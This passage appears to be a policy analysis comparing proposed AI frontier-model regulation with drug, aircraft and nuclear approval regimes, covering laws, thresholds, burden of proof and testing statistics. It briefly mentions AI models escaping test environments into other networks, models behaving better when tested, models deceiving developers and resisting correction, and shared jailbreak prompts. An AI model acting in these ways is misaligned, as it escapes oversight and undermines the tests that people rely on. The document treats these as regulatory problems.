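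European law may not cover such tests either. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. An internal evaluation of an unreleased model appears to fall under this exemption. On this reading, the Commission's new powers begin at launch, and a developer whose unreleased model breaks into another company's network would be subject to hacking and liability law instead.

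One objection to this argument is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and a test that reaches someone else's servers has left the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a trial that someone sets up outside a laboratory to gather data, which does not fit an escape very well. A better objection is that the Act already applies at one point during development, since a developer must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the computing threshold. That duty still leaves the developer free to test as it likes, as if a drug law protected pharmacy customers but not the volunteers in phase 1 trials.

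### What counts as one model

Approval applies to a specific product, so the regulator has to be able to tell one product from another. In one respect this is easier for AI than for aircraft. A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, and the regulator can use a short digital fingerprint of them to check whether the developer released the same model that the government tested. An AI regulator also has little need for an equivalent of the aircraft production certificate, because copying a file introduces no manufacturing defects.

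What a model can do depends on more than its weights. A developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. It can also give the model a web browser and a place to run code, remove the filters that block dangerous answers, or combine it with other models, as OpenAI did with two models in the July test. A regulator that had approved each of those two models separately would have learned little about what they could do together.

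The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9925), adds the computation used for later fine-tuning to that used for the original training run, so a developer could not escape the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The bill also requires a new report after a "substantial modification", such as a new feature or the release of the weights, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition is nearly circular, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write proper criteria.

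The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a clearer threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a change is. Someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of that computation.

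Internal use is a separate gap in the FRONTIER Act, which defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A developer that uses a new model for its own research has therefore not deployed it. Large developers would still have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the very largest would need an outside verifier to assess those risks and recommend corrections. But a developer could start using the model before anyone outside had examined it. Aviation law has no such gap, because it bans operating an uncertified aircraft rather than selling one. An aircraft maker that wanted to fly its own staff to meetings would need a certified airplane. An AI law that banned operation would cover internal use from the start, but it would also have to allow the experiments that produce the model.

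### Computing thresholds and capability thresholds

Most frontier AI laws cover models based on how much computation was used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. The version of New York's act that the legislature first passed also set the threshold at 10^26 operations, with a computing cost above $100 million. That version also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

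A computing threshold is useful because a developer can tell before training whether a model will cross it, while tests of the model's abilities have to wait until the model exists. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. When *Certified Safe* came out in 2024, no model had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations that President Biden's executive order used for reporting. An analysis cited by JD Supra, a legal news site, projected about 30 models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. A regulator staffed to examine a handful of models a year could have to examine dozens, many of them well behind the frontier.

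The compute threshold can also miss models that matter, because developers can get the same ability from less computation as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act directs the Commerce Department to consider advances in efficiency when it reviews the threshold, but allows it only to raise the number. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, at least for the most dangerous abilities. The EU's rules are more flexible. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 because of what it can do, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

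A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, uses a capability threshold. It covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Mark Warner's office, 2026). This includes combinations like the one in the Hugging Face incident, and models with dangerous abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out. Read literally, though, "could be modified" covers far too much, because almost any general model could be made dangerous with enough further training. The bill needs to limit how costly a modification can be and still count.

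A capability threshold also means that somebody must test a model to find out whether the law requires its developer to submit it for testing. Under Warner's bill, a board at NIST would write the evaluations and could change them as models improve. The developer would still have to run them, perhaps before it had finished training, and it would have an interest in a low score. Executive Order 14409 has the same problem, and its threshold is also classified.

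The two kinds of threshold work better together. The government can use planned computation to learn that a large model is coming, and capability tests during and after training to decide how much scrutiny it needs. This would miss a model that gains dangerous capabilities with little computation, so the regulator would also need a power like the Commission's to add models by name.

The FRONTIER Act adds a test of the developer's size. Its "large" tier requires revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Its "very large" tier requires revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. In a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin defended the approach as a way to leave smaller innovators alone. It also avoids some of the difficulty of deciding what counts as one model, because the duties apply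 to the company. But a firm that copied a leading developer's methods at a tenth of the cost could have a nearly equally capable model and far lighter duties.

### The "Certified Safe" scheme

*Certified Safe*, by Cole Salvador, sets out the most complete design for a staged AI process. Under this design, a developer must obtain a training authorization before training a model with an amount of computation above a high threshold. The developer tells the regulator what the model is, when training will take place and how it expects the model's capabilities to develop, and the regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.

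The regulator then monitors training and meanwhile writes a certification basis for the model, while the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each requirement. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies them and compares the results with the requirements. Aviation calls this step showing and finding compliance. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets out the conditions for deployment, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

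Salvador took most of this from the FAA, but the training authorization is closer to a reactor's construction permit, since the FAA lets anyone build a prototype. He wanted to start this early because a model could be stolen, or its developer could quietly use it without approval. He lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, among the scheme's five major challenges. The escapes of 2026 are another reason to start early, and probably a more persuasive one for legislators.

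The forecast of capabilities is the weak point. An engineer can calculate how a wing will bend before anyone builds it, but Salvador himself describes abilities that appear in models suddenly. He suggests estimating capabilities at checkpoints, the intermediate versions that developers save during training, to learn how predictable progress is. If the estimates are badly wrong, the regulator could at least stop and reconsider. A training authorization would then work like permission for a phase 1 trial, which the FDA can suspend when volunteers fall ill.

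### Warner's 45 days

Congress has considered much simpler schemes. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to a Department of Energy evaluation program before marketing them. A computing threshold would determine who had to take part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

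Warner's bill of July 2026, S. 5061, would give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before it entered commerce. The developer would have to provide the weights and the software needed to run them. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the NSA would only offer guidance, which the developer could ignore, and that the bill does not make release wait for the tests to finish. A developer that refused access would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without that guidance, which is a small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

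By September, Warner had a stronger version, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set technical standards and security controls, which would be enforceable, unlike the NSA's guidance. Developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. This still falls short of approval regulation if a developer may release the model once the 45 days end, whatever the board finds.

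On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Because the Senate never voted on the bill, its defeat that day shows little about how many senators supported it. Roll Call reports that Cruz argued the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating in haste. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill, but the Senate was about to leave Washington until after the November elections.

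### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This sounds like a license, but the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, and nothing about the model. It would be useful for the government to know who the developers were, but it would learn little else from the statement.

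The developer would have to publish a report on the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments before or upon release, so it could publish the report and release the model at the same time. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier, which would have access to internal records and report to the government at least every six months. Those reports are not tied to releases, so a company could train and launch a model between two reports.

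The bill would, however, give the Commerce Secretary the power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. This power covers all the stages that matter, including the testing that went wrong in July. But it is only for emergencies, and the Secretary would have to learn of the danger in time to use it.

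Stronger bills appeared in the first week of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which is approval regulation in the full sense. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI institute limit how fast a developer's models gain capability, or the inputs to their development, which would extend the government's power to training. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three.

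### How far mandatory submission could transfer

A duty to submit models before release would transfer easily to AI. Only a few companies build frontier models, and the largest American ones already give the government access to theirs, so a statute would mainly remove their freedom to refuse. The proposed periods of 21, 30, 45 and 90 days look more like political compromises than estimates of how long the tests take. A better rule would let the regulator pause the review period if the developer had withheld something or if it had found a problem in testing.

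Handing over a model's weights is riskier than handing over a drug application. A competitor who stole the application would learn how to make the drug but would still have to build a factory and win approval, whereas someone who stole the weights could use the model immediately. Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators would work inside the companies, so the weights would not have to be sent to another site, but the evaluators would depend more on the developer's equipment and goodwill.

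Requiring permission before dangerous tests and internal use would be harder to arrange, but it is probably the most valuable thing that AI regulators could borrow. As in the application for a first drug trial, a developer would describe how it will contain the model, who will monitor it and what result would make it stop. It could proceed if the regulator did not object within a short time. Ordinary development could continue without permission, as animal studies do. A drug company knows exactly when it gives the first dose, but a developer may run a new model with tools thousands of times a day, so requiring permission for each test would be impractical. The FAA's experimental certificate covers a program of flights rather than a single one, and an AI regulator could similarly approve a testing facility and a class of experiments.

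Developers have much less to submit before training. A developer can show how it will guard the weights and when it expects to finish, and the government can reasonably require both. But the developer cannot yet show that the model will be safe, so a regulator that refused permission on safety grounds would be relying on a forecast. Until forecasts improve, the training stage suits registration and security checks better than a judgment on the model's safety.

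## The standard a product must meet, and who has to prove it

A regulator needs a standard for judging a company's evidence. The law must also settle who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, which is called the burden of proof. In drug, aircraft and nuclear regulation the applicant loses, so a company cannot go ahead unless it shows that its product is safe enough. An American or British AI developer can release a model even if the evidence leaves its safety in doubt.

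### Substantial evidence that a drug works

A drug company must give the FDA "substantial evidence" that its product is effective. The statute defines this, without using percentages, as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims.

Companies commonly test a drug at a one-sided significance level of 0.025, a statistical convention under which a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck. It would pass two independent trials about once in 1,600 attempts. For decades the FDA generally expected two trials, although in 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence".

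In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that one trial with confirmatory evidence, previously the exception, would normally be enough. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products. Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen complained that Prasad and Makary had predicted a surge in drug development without citing any evidence.

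The FDA's draft guidance from June, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), gives the details. Confirmatory evidence might be trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or trials of similar drugs. If a company has only early-phase data to add, the main trial must be "highly persuasive", with a result that matters to patients, little missing data and similar effects across subgroups. The guidance is not binding, but the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), thinks it could shift part of the burden to the FDA, which may now have to justify asking for a second trial.

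The draft acknowledges that how much this matters depends on how likely the drug was to work before it was tested. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a trial detects 90 percent of those that do. One trial passes 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass do not work. A second trial leaves 81 good drugs and probably one useless drug at most. Confirmatory evidence has to screen out useless drugs as that second trial would, and if it is weak, patients will get more drugs that do nothing.

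Safety has no equivalent of the 0.025 convention. The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks when doctors use it as the label directs, and a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. Cancer patients, for example, accept side effects that would be intolerable in a headache pill. This balancing is harder to apply to AI, partly because general-purpose models have no single intended use. Also, a patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and most of the risk, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

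### One failure in a billion flight hours

An aircraft's maker "must show" that the design meets the published rules, normally those in force on the date it applied for certification, according to the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*. Fixing the date protects the maker from rule changes during a project. An application for a large airliner is normally valid for five years, which would be a very long time to freeze the rules for AI.

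Many of the requirements are specific enough for a yes-or-no test. The maker of a large airliner must show that everyone aboard can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. The airplane must be able to finish its flight after hitting a four-pound bird at cruising speed.

The FAA also limits the probability of failure for equipment such as flight controls. Any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, quotes the equivalent European standard, which is that the failure is not expected to happen during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type.

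The International Federation of Airworthiness starts with a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each kill people, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one per billion hours. This target is less exact than it looks because the figure of 100 is an assumption.

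The FAA also has a rule that doesn't depend on the number. An older version of its guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), tells designers to assume that single failures will happen and that others may follow during the same flight. No single failure should bring down the airplane, however improbable that failure is. This rule would be useful for AI because a regulator could apply it without knowing the odds of a failure. For example, it could reject a containment system in which one misconfigured server lets a model reach the internet.

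### Special conditions for new technology

A special condition is a regulation for one particular design, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a special condition?*. The FAA writes one when a "novel or unusual" feature makes its existing standards inadequate, and the condition must provide safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules.

Boeing's 787 shows the value and limits of this method. Boeing wanted to use large lithium-ion batteries, but the FAA had written its battery rules for older types. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions that required, among other things, a design that would prevent uncontrolled overheating. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, one battery caught fire in a parked airplane in Boston and another failed during a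 flight in Japan. The FAA grounded the 787 in the United States until Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

The FAA had identified the right danger six years earlier, but it accepted an analysis in which Boeing wrongly assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to its neighbors and start a fire. A regulator can write a sensible requirement for a new technology and still accept flawed evidence that a product meets it.

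AI regulators would need something like special conditions constantly, since each generation of models brings abilities that earlier rules may not cover. But they have no established level of safety to compare new models against. Requiring a new model to be no more dangerous than those already on the market would set a poor baseline if those models were unsafe, and the baseline would weaken whenever someone published a more dangerous open-weight model.

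### Adequate protection from reactors

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase, and the NRC has never defined it numerically. The NRC presumes that a plant that meets its regulations provides adequate protection, though it can demand more. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires.

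The NRC has had numerical safety goals since 1986. Accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying from cancer. Because these effects are difficult to calculate, NRC staff instead check that a reactor has less than one chance in 10,000 per year of core damage, and less than one in 100,000 of a large early release of radiation. With roughly 95 reactors operating in the United States, the core damage limit would allow about one damaged core per century.

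The NRC uses these goals to guide its decisions, but a company cannot get a license just by calculating that its reactor meets them. The reactor must also satisfy detailed rules on cooling, containment and emergency power, which protect against errors in the calculation. An AI regulator would need similar protection because its estimates would be less reliable.

### The British safety case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and lets the operator decide how to meet them. The operator has to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the plant is safe enough. In it, the operator explains what could go wrong, how likely each accident is, and what will prevent it or limit the damage. ONR's inspectors then look for weak assumptions, missing hazards and conclusions that the evidence does not support. If they aren't satisfied, ONR can withhold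 permission for the next stage of work.

British law requires the operator to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This test therefore takes cost into account, unlike the American test of adequate protection. An operator prosecuted for breaching this duty must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

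ONR also gives its inspectors numerical targets to help them decide where to spend their time. It generally expects a person living near a new plant to face a risk of less than one in 10,000 per year of being killed by an accident there. Once the risk is below one in a million, inspectors need not press for further improvements, though the operator's legal duty continues.

A safety case can cover a design that nobody anticipated, and writing one forces the operator to understand its own plant. Compliance with detailed rules is easier to check, but companies can mistake it for safety. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, criticized the American nuclear industry for making this mistake.

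Safety cases can be biased because the people who write them usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer had finished in 2005, was full of errors. The manufacturer had assumed that an airplane with such a long service record must be safe, and had left many of the hazards unresolved. No independent regulator had checked its work. ONR's inspectors provide an independent check, but the process is slow and expensive. In November 2025 a government-commissioned review led by the economist John Fingleton concluded that British nuclear regulation had become too complex and too averse to risk.

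Safety cases suit AI because developers change their methods faster than a regulator could rewrite detailed rules. But an AI institute's staff would have to find any flaws in a long technical argument by a company that knows far more about the model. An institute without excellent staff would do better with crude rules it could enforce.

### How much a clean test record proves

If a product fails at an unknown rate p and each trial is independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

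If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the company can rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were just below that and a million people later took the drug, nearly 1,000 would suffer liver failure.

For a catastrophic aircraft failure, the same arithmetic gives three billion flight hours without an accident, which would take a fleet of 1,000 airplanes flying day and night more than 340 years. Engineers instead test components and combine the results. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Demonstrating each pump's failure rate takes just 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a manufacturer can spread over many pumps. The calculation is wrong if one cause, such as contaminated fuel, can stop both pumps.

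Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get instructions for a nerve agent out of an AI model, and it refuses every time. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people make a million such attempts a day after release, the test result is compatible with up to 300 successes a day. The real number may be zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one success a day would require three million test attempts, all refused, which is feasible with software but would be impossible with patients.

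The bigger problem is that attackers do not choose prompts at random, and more test attempts would not solve it. Attackers study the model, drop what fails and share what works. One successful prompt posted online could work almost every time for everyone who copies it. The attempts in the test may not be independent either. If 10,000 prompts are variations on 50 ideas, they may provide little more information than 50 prompts, and then the bound is about 6 percent.

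Combining layers of protection helps less in AI than in aviation. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a filter that checks its answers. If each layer independently missed one attack in 1,000, both would miss one in a million. But an attacker will look for a request that gets past both. Bad fuel can also stop two pumps on an aircraft, but that usually happens by accident.

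Tests are good at showing that a model is dangerous, since one successful attack proves that the attack is possible, but they are much weaker evidence that a model is safe. The burden of proof therefore often decides the outcome. In doubtful cases, a regulator that had to prove danger would lose, as would a developer that had to prove safety.

### Harms without known probabilities

The 3/n calculation assumes that testers know what counts as a failure. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI regulators can always know this. They begin with the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid is an example, because people can imagine one but have no record of similar attacks from which to calculate its frequency.

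Tests can miss harms that nobody anticipated. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, with the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts ran such tests but did not include a large enough fall in house prices. AI red teams can likewise test only the scenarios they think of, and their results can also mislead if a model has seen the test questions in training or behaves better when tested than in use.

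Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that regulators should judge a technology by the worst scenario anyone can describe. Almost any technology would fail that test. People would respond to an emerging disaster, so a regulator should take their likely response into account.

Nuclear power offers a partial answer, because its engineers estimated the risk of accidents they had never seen. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 traced thousands of sequences of equipment failures and human mistakes that could lead to a meltdown, and estimated the chance of each. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study's account of how accidents happen was still valuable, because it had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk.

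Operating experience has since provided a rough check on such estimates. One reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide to date. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate in the NRC's goal, although the reactors differed greatly in design and regulation.

Developers could use the method in an AI safety case without claiming a reliable estimate of total risk. They can trace, step by step, how a model might escape from a test environment and show what would stop it at each point. They cannot do the same for a model's motives, because nobody can list the components that produce them. Hatz reports that critics of nuclear comparisons point to disagreement about AI's risks and to its fast, uncertain development. Both make probability estimates harder to defend, but a regulator can still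 ask how a specific accident would unfold.

### China's numerical pass marks

China has set pass marks for generative AI anyway. A company must complete a filing procedure, which works much like a license, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Companies whose products only call on a model that has already been through this procedure complete a lighter registration with local authorities. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice listing the latest approvals. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives the February totals as 796 and 481.

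The technical standard behind it took effect on November 1, 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The test, described in an appendix, uses at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000. The model should also refuse at least 95 percent of sampled questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. Evaluators also sample the training data, and at least 96 percent of the items checked by hand must be acceptable.

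The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea that other regulators could copy, because without it a developer could pass with a model that refuses everything. The Chinese version covers questions about the country's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model cannot avoid politics.

The 31 risks are mostly about content. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, discrimination, defamation, stealing trade secrets and violating privacy. The list has no category for helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computers or escaping human control. A pass mark of 90 percent would be far too low for those dangers, since a model could pass while giving weapon designs to one in ten people who asked. The mark is loose even for ordinary content, because a model whose true pass rate was exactly 90 percent would pass a 1,000-question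 sample about half the time.

The standard is also less binding than its numbers make it look. China has both mandatory and recommended national standards, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's New National Standard* explains, and this one is recommended. However, its introduction describes it as support for the filing and registration process, so ignoring it would be risky for a company. The English translation's editors, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question whether the government can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

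Chinese officials have also considered the larger dangers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a separate government-backed framework that covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control over AI. One of its countermeasures is to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. A more recent draft standard would sort AI applications into five security levels, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. But the numerical pass marks apply to the content risks.

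China's example is therefore a weaker reply to Carpenter and Ezell than it first appears. A government can set a pass mark for forbidden speech because it decides what is forbidden and evaluators can recognize a failure by reading the answer. But a government can't decide by decree how likely a model is to help cause an epidemic.

### Standards that could bind developers now

*Certified Safe* names writing the requirements as one of the main obstacles to approving frontier models. The requirements would have to be specific, demonstrable and comprehensive, but these aims conflict. A requirement that the model solve fewer than 5 percent of a given set of hacking tasks is specific and testable, but it covers only a small part of the danger. No experiment could demonstrate a requirement as comprehensive as "the model will not cause a catastrophe."

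Some binding standards could transfer to AI now because an inspector can check compliance. A government could require developers to protect model weights to a set level, keep dangerous tests off networks connected to the internet, record what their AI agents do, and have a tested way to shut them down. These rules resemble the airliner evacuation test. They would have addressed the escapes of summer 2026 more directly than any benchmark score, though they would not prove that a model was safe.

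Standards for what a model can do would need frequent revision. *Certified Safe* notes that model scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, rose from little better than guessing before 2020 to slightly above expert level by 2024. A pass mark written into a statute would soon be obsolete, so Congress could instead set the goal and let the regulator change the tests, as the FDA can change what it expects of a clinical trial without a new law.

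Who writes the standard matters as much as what it requires. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked that the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards. Safety cases are compatible with this demand if the regulator publishes the principles it will apply and makes its own judgment of the developer's argument. California's law is incompatible with it because each developer writes its own framework.

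### Moving the burden before the standards exist

Drug and nuclear regulators put the burden of proof on applicants before writing detailed standards, which grew out of arguments over actual applications. The drug law of 1938 asked for "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" when the modern clinical trial barely existed. The 1962 law required "well-controlled" studies, but the FDA did not spell out in a regulation what these had to involve until 1970. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors for years before it adopted general design criteria in 1971. These are close precedents for making AI developers meet a standard nobody has written, though developers could object that this is unfair.

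This gives a regulator wide discretion. It can refuse one company and approve another on similar evidence, or give way to political pressure without visibly breaking a rule. The uncertainty would also be harder on a small developer than on one that could afford a large staff to negotiate. Publishing the reasons for each decision would reduce the problem, since later applicants could see which arguments the regulator had accepted.

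A worse problem arises if the law requires developers to prove something nobody can prove. Requiring proof that a highly capable model would never escape human control, for example, would amount to a ban. Some people want a ban, but legislators who agree should vote for one openly rather than create it through an impossible test.

A more workable rule would apply the burden of proof to particular dangers. A developer that could not show its model lacked a dangerous ability would have to protect the model as if it had that ability. Anthropic did this voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make certain weapons. Under a statute, the regulator would decide whether the evidence was good enough and whether the safeguards were in place. Developers would have a reason to pay for better tests,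 since the results could free them from expensive precautions.

That rule works only while there are precautions that would be adequate if the danger were real. Against theft or misuse, developers have access controls, filters and monitoring, which a regulator can test by attacking them. Safeguards against a model that might deceive its developer and resist correction are much less certain. If neither the developer nor the regulator could show whether these safeguards would work, a law that put the burden of proof on the developer would stop the release, while one that put it on the regulator would allow it.

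## Who runs the tests, and how the regulator checks them

When the law makes a company prove that its product is safe, the company also produces most of the proof. Drug makers organize and pay for clinical trials, aircraft makers fly the prototypes, and power companies submit the safety calculations for a reactor. Regulators don't have the staff to do all this themselves, and the company usually knows the product better. But the company also stands to make or lose a lot of money depending on the results. Regulators have spent decades developing methods to catch companies that hide bad results or make up good ones, and AI institutes can use very few of these methods.

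### Catching hidden and invented results

If a company could secretly run ten trials of a useless drug and report only the best one, it would have about a 22 percent chance of getting at least one success to show the FDA, given a 2.5 percent chance that each trial succeeds by luck. Registration makes this selective reporting much harder. The company has to send the FDA each trial plan, including the outcome it will measure, before the trial starts. Since 2007, federal law has also required companies to list most trials after phase 1 on a public website.

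Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, showed in 2008 how much difference this makes. He and his colleagues took 74 antidepressant trials from the FDA's files and looked for them in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 had never been published, and 11 had been published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, although the FDA had judged only about half of the 74 positive.

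The FDA also receives results patient by patient, so its statisticians can redo the company's analysis. Carpenter and Ezell note that the regulator follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the firm, though less precisely. Inspectors then visit some of the clinics and compare the company's data with the patients' medical records. In 2002 they inspected the clinic of an Alabama doctor who had enrolled more than 400 people in a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek, more than any other doctor in the study. She had invented much of her data, and a court later sent her to prison.

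In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a private company in Illinois, ran animal studies for many makers of drugs and pesticides. An FDA pathologist became suspicious of its work in 1976, and investigators found that it had fabricated results. The scandal led the FDA to issue rules in 1978 that require a laboratory to keep its raw data and have a quality assurance unit separate from the staff running the study. A jury convicted three former company officials in 1983.

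Aviation and nuclear regulators rely more on watching the work in person. The FAA may send an engineer to witness an important test. One of the NRC's 18 quality assurance criteria for nuclear plants requires that the people who check the work have enough independence from cost and schedule pressure. The NRC also stations its own inspectors full time at every operating plant.

Anyone who knowingly lies to a federal agency about something material can go to prison for up to five years. Companies may worry more about the regulator's own powers. If the FDA finds a pattern of false data, it can stop reviewing a company's applications until the company shows that its data are reliable, and the delay could cost far more than a fine.

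### How the FAA hands its work to company staff

In aviation, the company often also does part of the regulator's job, through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program. A manufacturer applies by showing that it has qualified people and written procedures, and the FAA specifies which decisions it may make on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who represent the FAA, although the company still pays their salaries.

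For each new design, the manufacturer proposes a certification plan, and the FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to the unit. For example, after a Boeing engineer outside the unit calculates that a bracket is strong enough, a member of the unit checks the calculation against the rule and signs a form saying the bracket complies. The FAA generally accepts the signature without redoing the work, but it audits the unit and can take its authority away.

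The FAA would struggle to work without delegation. In 2019 its acting head told senators that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees. Delegation also lets people who understand the airplane do the checking. The danger is that their careers depend on the company whose work they check.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, and in some maneuvers they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. The company wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training.

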